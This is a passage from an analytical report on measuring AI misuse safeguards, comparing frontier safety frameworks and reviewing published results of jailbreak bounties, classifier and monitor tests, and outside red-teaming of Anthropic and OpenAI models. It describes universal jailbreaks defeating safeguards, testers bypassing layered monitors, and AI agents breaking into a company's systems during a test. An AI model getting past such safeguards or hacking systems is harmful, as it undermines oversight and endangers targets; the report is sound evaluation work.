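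The safety case leaves threats that develop within days as an open problem, which recent models have made more pressing for cyberattacks. In December 2026, AISI reported a test in which two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, took over a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both medians are under two days, while the safety case counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. If a jailbreak gave criminals the same abilities, an attack could be over long before a one-month response had begun.

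The test had no human defenders, the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Causing $500 million of damage would also take much more than breaking into one network. The result therefore doesn't show that large-scale harm takes less than two days, but it does make two weeks a doubtful minimum for hacking. A developer that wanted to use the uplift model for hacking would first have to justify that minimum.

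Protecting the targets helps against both fast and slow attacks, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a jailbreak. The uplift model can represent this protection as less damage per successful attack or a lower chance of success. In the earlier example, if companies recovered better and so cut the damage from each successful attack from $100 million to $50 million, the safeguards would need to add about 56 days instead of 75.

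## What AI companies' frameworks promise: safeguards in words or in numbers

A developer with an uplift model could publish its safeguard target as a number, such as 75 days of evasion, but AI companies rarely do. Twelve of the companies that made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul have since published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks describe in words what the safeguards must achieve, and the few figures they contain are hard to connect to a level of risk.

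### Outcomes described in words

Stelling and colleagues, who graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, judged that OpenAI describes the goals of its misuse safeguards more fully than any other company. The version of OpenAI's framework they graded has three criteria for these safeguards: robustness (resisting jailbreaks), usage monitoring (detecting harmful actions) and trust-based access (restricting access to vetted users).

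Together these measures cover much of what a filter's block rate leaves out. A ransomware gang would have to find a jailbreak, avoid detection while using it, and get past the vetting. But OpenAI sets no measurable level for any of the three, so outsiders can't work out how much monitoring would make up for a weak filter. It also lists "potential safeguards" without committing to them, and declines to say how much security is enough to protect a model's weights.

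OpenAI is more willing to use figures for risk. A model reaches one of its capability thresholds if it produces a generation's worth of AI improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures help determine when safeguards are necessary, but not how effective they must be.

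Anthropic's main standard, ASL-3, is a set of safeguards. Until October 2024, the label also covered levels of model capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model above certain capability thresholds only with these safeguards in place. For misuse, Stelling and colleagues quote the standard as requiring that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

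Anthropic could have quantified each of the loose terms, with a budget for "realistic", a probability for "highly unlikely", a share of requests for "consistently" and an uplift estimate for "greatly". Under its wording, a universal jailbreak would breach the standard and one leaked answer would not, which is the right distinction. But two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a jailbreak that works on three questions out of ten is a breach.

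Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The promised protections include filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the company's first filters of this type.

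Running the same attacks against the old and new filters could show whether Anthropic keeps this promise. The promise sets a minimum standard that guards against decline, but it doesn't show that the first filters were good enough. The standard also stays the same when the model becomes more dangerous, whereas a KCI threshold should rise with the KRI.

The outcome that version 2.2 required is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Developers should make "a strong argument" that using or stealing their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but says it can't guarantee that, because attackers keep adapting.

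For a more dangerous class of models, those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic's plan falls short of its own recommendation. It recommends that even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, which probably also means security near RAND's level 4. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic publishes the plan and the recommendation side by side, but readers can't tell from them how much risk the gap leaves.

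### Security levels and a risk score

Google DeepMind comes closest to the form of a SaferAI pair. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, links capability thresholds to security levels on the RAND scale and gives a reason for each link. For example, thieves could use a stolen model that is good at AI research to build more powerful models, so the company recommends much stronger security at that threshold. But these security levels are recommendations rather than requirements, and they don't quantify the risk they remove. The company is much less definite about misuse, listing measures it "may include".

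NVIDIA scores risk numerically, defining it as "likelihood x severity x observability", and describes a score falling from 49 to 5 with safeguards in place. This would be a 90% reduction in risk, allowing a leak fraction of about 10%, only if the three factors are measurements rather than ratings. On a rating scale, a one-point drop in likelihood could mean halving the probability of harm or cutting it a hundredfold. A developer could also improve the score by making an attack easier to notice, even if the attack remained just as likely to succeed. Stelling and colleagues call the scoring sophisticated but find no apparent connection between it and any risk scenario.

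### SaferAI's grades

In the December 2025 grading, Stelling and colleagues turned the SaferAI framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies on each, giving more credit for firm commitments than for phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%.

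Four of the criteria concern the targets for deployment safeguards and containment. The scores of seven companies show how much more often the frameworks use words than numbers:

| Company | Deployment target in words | Deployment target in numbers | Containment target in words | Containment target in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
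| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for numerical deployment targets, so a company that wanted to set one would have no good example to copy. Google DeepMind scored 50% for a numerical containment target because it uses the RAND levels. That score seems generous, since the RAND scale doesn't include probabilities. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, earned the highest mark in the table for detailed security requirements at each capability level, such as making theft of the model weights "highly unlikely".

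No company scored above 50% for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 50% for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats, and six companies scored 10% or less. The companies could hardly have scored higher, because none of the twelve states a tolerance that combines probability with severity.

The overall scores are a poor guide to companies' KCIs, since the KCI criteria make up less than 5% of the total. On those criteria alone, Google DeepMind leads with 38%, followed by OpenAI with 32%, G42 with 25% and Anthropic with 24%. The scoring weights also give companies little reason to adopt numerical targets. Going from zero to full marks on numerical deployment targets would add less than one percentage point to a company's overall score, while doing the same for an oversight body outside the board of directors would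 add 2.5 points.

SaferAI graded the companies against its own standard, so a company with a different but sound approach would lose marks. It also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The graders could give each criterion only one of seven values, with none between 50% and 75%, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means very little.

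A larger limitation is that SaferAI graded companies' documents rather than their practice. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where such results usually appear. Other companies may do more than they promise. The choice of evidence can change the ranking. SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, so a lax threshold could earn as much credit as a strict one.

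The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite. Version 3.4 would probably lose marks for moving its required outcome into a recommendation, and might gain some for its new risk reports.

### xAI's two limits

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains the clearest numerical limits on a model's behaviour. The company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things such as biological weapons. The model's dishonesty rate must also be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie and checks whether it contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief.

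Even so, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for numerical deployment targets and only 10% for numerical KRI thresholds. They write that no company specifies a measurable safeguard threshold, such as "refusal rate >99%". That statement is too strong, because xAI's answer rate of below 1 in 20 is the same kind of threshold, only less strict.

The score itself is easier to defend and may reflect the wording of the criterion. To earn credit, a company must give a control target for each KRI threshold, so that reaching a certain capability triggers a certain standard, but xAI's limit is the same for every model. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI doesn't tie its safeguards to capability levels, and they give it 10% for showing that its thresholds keep risk below a tolerance. The limits may have contributed to xAI's higher scores elsewhere, including 50% for deployment targets in words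 and 25% for assurance targets.

A fixed limit allows more risk as models improve. Suppose, generously, that an answer rate of 5% lets through only 5% of the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If a model would cause an average of 0.2 catastrophes a year without safeguards, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 1% with them. If a later model would cause one a year, the chance would be almost 5%, and at five a year it would be 22%, but xAI would meet its limit in all three cases.

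The assumption is generous because an attacker can try more than once, and 20 independent attempts would produce at least one answer 64% of the time. The result also depends on which queries xAI includes. In a test with 900 blunt requests and 100 that use known jailbreaks, a model that refused every blunt request and answered 40 of the jailbreaks would pass with an answer rate of 4%, even though 40% of the jailbreaks worked.

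xAI's answer rate might look like a KRI, because it comes from testing a model on dangerous questions. But the test covers the model with its safeguards on, so a low score can mean either that the model doesn't know the answers or that it refuses to give them. Taken as a KRI, the score would lead to a circular result: a very dangerous model would appear to need no safeguards because its safeguards made it look harmless. The answer rate is therefore a KCI, and a useful one only alongside a separate measure of what the model can do without safeguards.

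MASK is harder to classify. A high dishonesty rate is a sign of danger in a model that runs unsupervised, which makes it a KRI. But developers also train models to be honest, and if that training counts as a safeguard, the score is a KCI, because it measures whether the training worked. Under xAI's limit of 1 in 2, a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. The limit has no visible basis in either case, because xAI states no tolerance for the risk of losing control of a model.

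xAI's limits are still worth having. Anyone with access to the model and a similar set of questions could check them, and could argue that 1 in 20 is too many. Nobody can do either with "appropriate safeguards".

### The case for words

Anthropic's history provides some of the best evidence for stating safeguards in words, because the company tried numbers first. Its original 2023 policy required evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that a model would still be safe if developers scaled it up before the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer, explaining that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to say how large it should be. It also lengthened the interval to six months, because it found that the shorter one led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

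A threshold stated as a number can also be as ambiguous as one stated in words. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds depends on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. After Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. In July it revised the threshold again to make clear that a model does not cross it if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

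These examples concern capability tests. Safeguards are probably even harder to measure with a number, because attackers adapt to them. If a company promised a certain score on a public jailbreak benchmark, its engineers would have a reason to train the model against the attacks in that benchmark, while criminals would look for others. The company could meet its target every year while its real protection got worse. A broader promise, for example that novices will not get sustained help with a weapon, would still cover the new attacks.

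Listing safeguards in advance has a similar problem. Anthropic says that specifying controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. A company could then adopt a better safeguard without breaking its own policy or keeping an obsolete measure only to comply with it.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, which gave up its unilateral pledge to pause, it presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* agrees that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

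### The case for numbers

Numbers in a policy make small lapses easier to identify. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It could identify the lapse only because the policy set a deadline, which a promise to test models "regularly" would not have done.

Numbers make it easier to see when a company weakens its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August left out. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Outsiders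 could make that comparison only because the draft was specific. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

Readers can also see when a company weakens a safeguard stated in words. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders as well as those working for a state. The change was in a footnote, but Anthropic had published a marked-up copy of the policy and a note explaining the edit. A good change log therefore provides some of what advocates of numbers want. However, a company can also start to interpret "highly unlikely" more loosely without changing the text, and a change log would not record that.

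Numbers would also, in principle, make companies easier to compare. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels", and nobody can say whether that is stricter than requiring a strong argument that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Percentages would be comparable only if they came from the same test. Otherwise, a company could look safer because its test was easier. A company whose model answered 1 in 20 very difficult jailbreaks might be safer than one whose model answered 1 in 100 blunt requests.

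The law is also starting to rely on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could enforce a numerical threshold such as "fewer than 1 in 20" more easily than a requirement for "a strong argument", which gives cautious companies a legal reason to remove numbers from their frameworks.

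### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that developers should measure their safeguards. Campos and colleagues accept security levels in place of numbers for containment. Anthropic says its new risk reports, due every three to six months, quantify risk across all its deployed models. These reports must cover residual risk.

The disagreement is about whether a company should fix the required result before it sees the evidence, and about who decides whether the evidence is good enough. An outsider can compare a result with a number set in advance, but somebody has to judge whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide. Stelling and colleagues, who take the other side, accept that outside audits can hold a company to account even without firm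 public commitments.

The case for stating safeguards in words depends heavily on independent reviewers, and there are few of them. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, asks for one. Otherwise, external review remains a goal. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Until independent review is more common, the company that makes the strong argument will usually also be the one that accepts it, which is a good reason to want at least some numbers now.

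### A middle form

A company can state its lasting aim in words and its current test in numbers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this. According to Stelling and colleagues, it required the company to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show a deployed system's risk was within the accepted range. The policy didn't have to include the number, but the company had to decide what would count as success before looking at the results.

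A target can also be comparative. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This target gets harder as outside attackers improve, so it doesn't go out of date like a fixed score. However, it measures the testers rather than the safeguards, and a company could meet it most easily by running a weak bounty programme.

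A middle form for the ransom case might have three parts. The policy would state that criminal groups must not be able to get sustained help with an attack. Before testing each new model, the company would publish a figure for it, such as 75 days of evasion by outside testers with a stated budget, along with the risk model behind the figure. The company could change the figure later, but it would have to explain why in public before seeing the test results.

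This would answer several of the objections to numbers. The company could replace a bad metric whenever it released a new model, and an engineer who trained a model to pass one test could not count on the next model facing the same test. The wording of the policy would still apply if criminals found a way around the metric. Koessler and colleagues' worry about binding limits would also be less serious, because a missed figure could trigger an outside review instead of automatically deciding whether the model is released.

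The company would still choose the figure, and it could choose one it already expected to meet. Publishing the risk model would help, because critics could then recalculate the target using their own assumptions. For example, if a company published a target of "1 in 20", critics could work out the yearly risk it was accepting only if it also published an estimate of how much harm the model would do without safeguards.

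## Safeguard effectiveness figures reported at model launches

AI companies rarely promise a measured level of protection against misuse, although xAI has set a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted requests its models answer. Some companies publish test results for their safeguards when they release a model, usually in a system card, which describes how the company tested the model. Anthropic and OpenAI published many such figures in 2025, when neither could rule out that some of its new models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

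Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results for the classifiers around Claude Opus 4, released that May. OpenAI uses similar monitors and reported one figure for them in the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives several figures for a model that browses the web and runs programs, and OpenAI published more with GPT-5 in August.

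| Source | System | What testers counted | Result | Test and attackers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reports that answered all ten questions | 0 of 113 | 183 active bounty hunters, about 4,700 hours | About 44% of ordinary traffic refused |
| Sharma and colleagues | Improved classifiers on a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jailbreak attempts blocked | Over 95% (14% without classifiers) | Automated attempts, no human attackers | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computing |
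| Anthropic | Older classifiers, not in production | People who answered all eight questions | 4 of the 339 who got past the first | Public challenge; the four averaged 50 hours | No figure |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 classifiers before release | Attacks blocked | 99.7% | 10,000 variants of known jailbreaks | No figure |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 classifiers before release | Attacks blocked | 98.3% | Replayed attacks from an earlier bug bounty | No figure |
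| OpenAI | Monitor for o3 and o4-mini | Unsafe conversations caught | 305 of 309 (98.7%) | Replayed conversations from about 1,000 hours of red teaming | No figure |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, topic filter | Biology content caught | 96.0% | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 26% of flagged content was not biology |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, second monitor | Dangerous biology content caught | 83.8% | Hard cases, including earlier misses | 35% of flagged content was acceptable |
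| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, early versions | Universal attacks found | 7 | AISI, four rounds with inside access | No figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Practically useful jailbreaks found | 3 in about 380 hours | 19 testers with biology PhDs | No figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Attempts that worked | 277 of 28,367 (0.98%) | Users of a public red-teaming platform | No figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Jailbreaks that passed every layer | 1 | AISI, with inside access | No figure |

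### Percentages of different things

Several of these percentages measure recall, the share of harmful items in a test set that a monitor catches. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI simulated how its new monitor would have handled 309 conversations that red teamers had marked as unsafe, and found that it would have missed four.

Three months later, the second monitor for ChatGPT agent had a recall of 83.8%. OpenAI built the later test set from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that its protection had got worse. The o3 test was easier in one important way, because blocked attackers couldn't try something else. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it relies on human monitoring for attackers who adapt.

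A recall figure can also partly reflect a threshold the developer chose. ChatGPT agent has a fast filter that picks out anything to do with biology and a slower monitor that judges whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI set the filter's threshold so that recall would be at least 95%, and the 96.0% in the table follows from that choice. A lower threshold would have caught more biology content but also sent more harmless conversations to the slower monitor.

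Multiplying these figures gives only a rough estimate of how often all three layers fail, because the figures come from different test sets and a prompt that gets an unsafe answer from the model may well get past the monitor too. By this calculation, which OpenAI doesn't make, the filter and the monitor would together catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.96 × 0.838). The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the difficult prompts written by expert red teamers, so about 2.4% of such prompts would get a dangerous answer past all three layers. The true rate could be higher or lower.

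Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a virology test. Both tests leave out the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic doesn't want to block everything in them, so a rate below 100% doesn't by itself mean the classifiers failed. On material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack, the classifiers blocked 100%.

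The 98.3% figure is more informative because Anthropic ran the same attacks against an older system, which blocked 93.1%. The share that got through therefore fell by about three quarters, from 6.9% to 1.7%. All the attacks had originally extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. However, the attackers had developed them against an early version of the classifiers, so the result doesn't show how well the new version would block people who could learn from its refusals.

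### Hours of human effort

Tests with live attackers avoid that problem. For the prototype classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through the bug bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nobody got all ten under that standard, and when the graders required full detail, the most successful person got six.

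Sharma and colleagues summarise the result as over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. This figure is the cautious end of an estimate that averages 4,720 hours and relies partly on participants' own reports of their working time.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. A software error had let a short stretch of text through after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a KCI for the whole system should include such failures, since a criminal could use the text whichever part had failed.

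In the later public challenge, four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question went on to answer all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. The difference from the earlier result may partly reflect how long each person worked. Even if they worked 4,720 hours in total, the 183 participants in the earlier test averaged only about 26 hours each, less than the fastest of the four needed. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of what one persistent person could do. The classifiers and questions also differed between the two tests. Anthropic warns that its production classifiers may be easier to beat than those in the challenge because they are smaller and have to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

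Fifty hours is a little over a week of full-time work for a skilled attacker, while the worked example of evasion effort needed 75 days. A novice would presumably take longer. The methods the four found didn't transfer easily between questions, and after seven answers, the eighth still took at least three hours.

Anthropic also scored the successful answers for technical detail. On average, they scored lower than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other. The contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores don't show how good their answers could have become.

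The effort needed to jailbreak GPT-5 depends heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. The 19 testers filed 46 reports in about 380 hours, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be useful for a weapon, or one every 127 hours. OpenAI also said its monitor would have blocked those three, so none would have reached a user. All three counts are defensible, and a company that hadn't chosen one in advance could report whichever looked best.

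Users of a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful attempts and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

### What outside testers found

Before ChatGPT agent launched, AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI repaired its safeguards between rounds and reports that it patched all seven. For GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's own refusals and one that bypassed every layer of protection. OpenAI was still working on a patch when it published the system card.

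OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitors' reasoning about what to block. AISI could also have certain safeguards switched off, which lets a tester defeat one layer at a time. Its results therefore show that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not how long an outsider without these advantages would need to do it.

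OpenAI argues that anyone developing the GPT-5 jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and lost their account. A test with ChatGPT agent provides some evidence for this. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process, which flagged every active tester for review, and staff banned them all. This is one of the few published results on account bans, but it doesn't show how quickly the bans would have come or whether the testers could have continued with new accounts.

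FAR.AI had less time and inside information than AISI, and reached a milder conclusion. In 40 hours on ChatGPT agent, it found three weaknesses that defeated some of the layers. In 80 hours on GPT-5, it found one attack that might have bypassed the monitoring, but the attack made the model's answers much worse. If OpenAI had set a KCI threshold of "no universal jailbreak that preserves the quality of answers", GPT-5 would have met it in FAR.AI's test and probably failed it in AISI's. A threshold of this kind therefore has to specify the testers' access and working time.

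### The price in refusals and computing

A filter's block rate means little without the share of legitimate requests it also blocks, since a filter that refused every request would block every harmful one. The prototype that withstood the bug bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which is too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues then built the improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. This version covered only chemical weapons, and no human attacked it in the study. The paper's abstract gives its figures soon after the 3,000-hour figure, so readers could easily attribute them to the prototype, which nobody broke. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it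 wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published block rates to a tenth of a percentage point but described the safeguards' drawbacks in words. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it expects wrongful blocks to affect "a narrow range of traffic" and calls the extra computing moderate. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, which helps to limit both.

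OpenAI reports precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the category. The second monitor's precision was 64.7%, so about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. The test set was full of borderline cases, and precision also depends on how common dangerous content is, so the share of wrongful flags could be quite different in ordinary traffic, where almost nobody asks about weapons.

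Repairing a safeguard can also make it block more legitimate questions. Anthropic took about 16,000 red-team prompts, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. Successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of legitimate questions blocked on an advanced biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A developer could address these problems by choosing a fixed false-refusal rate before it measures protection. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with the improved classifiers, setting upper limits on wrongful refusals and then looking for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A KCI such as "blocks 95% of these attacks while refusing no more than 0.5% of legitimate requests" would be much harder to meet by refusing so many requests that the product becomes useless.

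### The record in 2026

Launch reports included more figures during 2025. OpenAI went from a single figure for the o3 monitor to results from several groups of testers for GPT-5. But some of the figures were not new. The GPT-5 system card repeats the recall and precision figures for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI reused the monitors and did not retest them. Those figures might not hold for GPT-5, which may phrase its answers differently.

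Since then the trend has been harder to judge, partly because the tests have shifted from biology to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from February, covers the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the extension of the corresponding safeguards to a general-purpose model. AISI reportedly built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex with a pass rate of 0.778 on a set of prohibited hacking requests. This result doesn't show whether protection improved after GPT-5, because the earlier figures concern biology.

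Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. FAR.AI ran an automated search to estimate the cost of jailbreaks for its leaderboard, and found none for GPT-5.6 Sol after spending over $14,000. The two tests may have covered different kinds of requests, but a developer that quoted only FAR.AI's result would make its safeguards look much stronger than one that quoted only AISI's.

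*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which is meant to be efficient enough for everyday use. AISI, FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked "various versions" of it. This outside testing is welcome, but a result for one version is only indirect evidence about the version customers get.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it stated some of its main safety claims as comparisons. According to its overview, Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. Such a comparison can show progress but, like xAI's fixed limit, it doesn't account for how dangerous the new model is without its safeguards.

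In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented this. This evidence has the same limitation as the replayed conversations for o3, since it concerns an attack that had already happened. OpenAI is more cautious about the model's own behaviour, and six days after the launch it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution would be appropriate for most of the misuse safeguard results.

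### Why 98% recall is not a 98% cut in risk

Recall is the share of harmful items in a test set that a monitor catches, usually with every item weighted equally. Risk reduction is the percentage by which safeguards lower the harm attackers would otherwise do. The two percentages can differ widely.

If all four conversations that the o3 monitor missed had used the same method, the monitor would stop every attacker except those who knew that method. Recall on the test set would be 98.7% however many attackers knew it. The reduction in risk would depend on how many serious attackers learned the method, which the test set does not measure.

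Even a simple success rate needs a baseline. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from their bounty programme against several versions of the model. With both classifiers, 0.5% of the prompts worked, but only 16% worked on a model with no safeguards, probably because attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The safeguards therefore cut successes by about 97%. This leaves a leak fraction of about 3%, so reading the 0.5% as the leak fraction would underestimate it by a factor of six.

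A block rate can also understate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model of a long scientific project in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets a partial one. If the project had ten steps and needed a detailed answer at every one, it would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A safeguard that blocked just 40% of questions would therefore remove more than 99% of the risk. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each, which are both generous to the safeguard.

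An uplift trial gets closer to what the pairing needs if one group uses an unguarded model. Anthropic ran such a trial with 24 novices in three groups of eight, who had two or three days to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had the guarded model and a working jailbreak from an expert. The leak fraction would be the jailbreak group's improvement over the internet group, divided by the unguarded group's improvement over the internet group. Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak and internet groups, while the unguarded group did significantly better. This suggests that the leak was small, perhaps zero, but with such small groups the trial could have missed a substantial one. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may preserve more of the model's ability.

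OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT agent had no group using an unguarded model. Novices answered quiz questions about two biological agents with and without the guarded model. Their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The results are some evidence that the released product gave novices little help, but they don't show how much the safeguards contributed, because an unguarded model might not have helped much with those questions either.

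### Two figures in the residual-risk formula

The yearly chance of a harmful event, 1 − exp(−*rL*), depends on both the rate without safeguards, *r*, and the leak fraction, *L*.

The o3 monitor missed 1.3% of unsafe conversations. If that were the leak fraction, the chance of an event in a given year would be about 1.3% with a rate of one event a year without safeguards, and about 0.05% with a rate of 0.04. OpenAI doesn't give this rate, *r*. It had judged o3 and o4-mini to be below its threshold for serious biological risk, so *r* may have been low, but it can't be calculated from that judgment.

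The 1.3% miss rate is also per conversation, while *L* has to describe campaigns. At that rate, a campaign of 50 independent conversations would succeed 48% of the time if it needed one answer and about 0.05% of the time if it needed five. OpenAI's published recall is compatible with either success rate and any rate between them.

Anthropic has published a figure that looks more like a leak fraction. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4 to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If attackers could do harm only on those days, *L* would be at most 10% to 20%. With a tolerance of 1% a year, *r* could then be at most 0.05 to 0.1. The model would therefore be acceptable only if, without safeguards, it would cause at most one catastrophe every 10 to 20 years.

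Both inputs are weak. The number of days is a forecast that leaves out jailbreaks circulating privately. For *r*, Anthropic says nobody can yet quantify the risk with solid real-world statistics, so it declines to set a numerical target for its safeguards.

| Input to the formula | Monitor for o3 and o4-mini | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year without safeguards | Missing | Missing; Anthropic considers it unquantifiable for now |
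| Share of campaigns that succeed | Missing; only conversations counted | Missing; only days of availability forecast |
| Attackers who adapt | Left to human monitoring | Partly covered by bounties and rapid repairs |
| Harm from the attacks that get through | Missing | Lower-quality answers expected, by an unstated amount |
| Risk tolerance | Missing | Missing |

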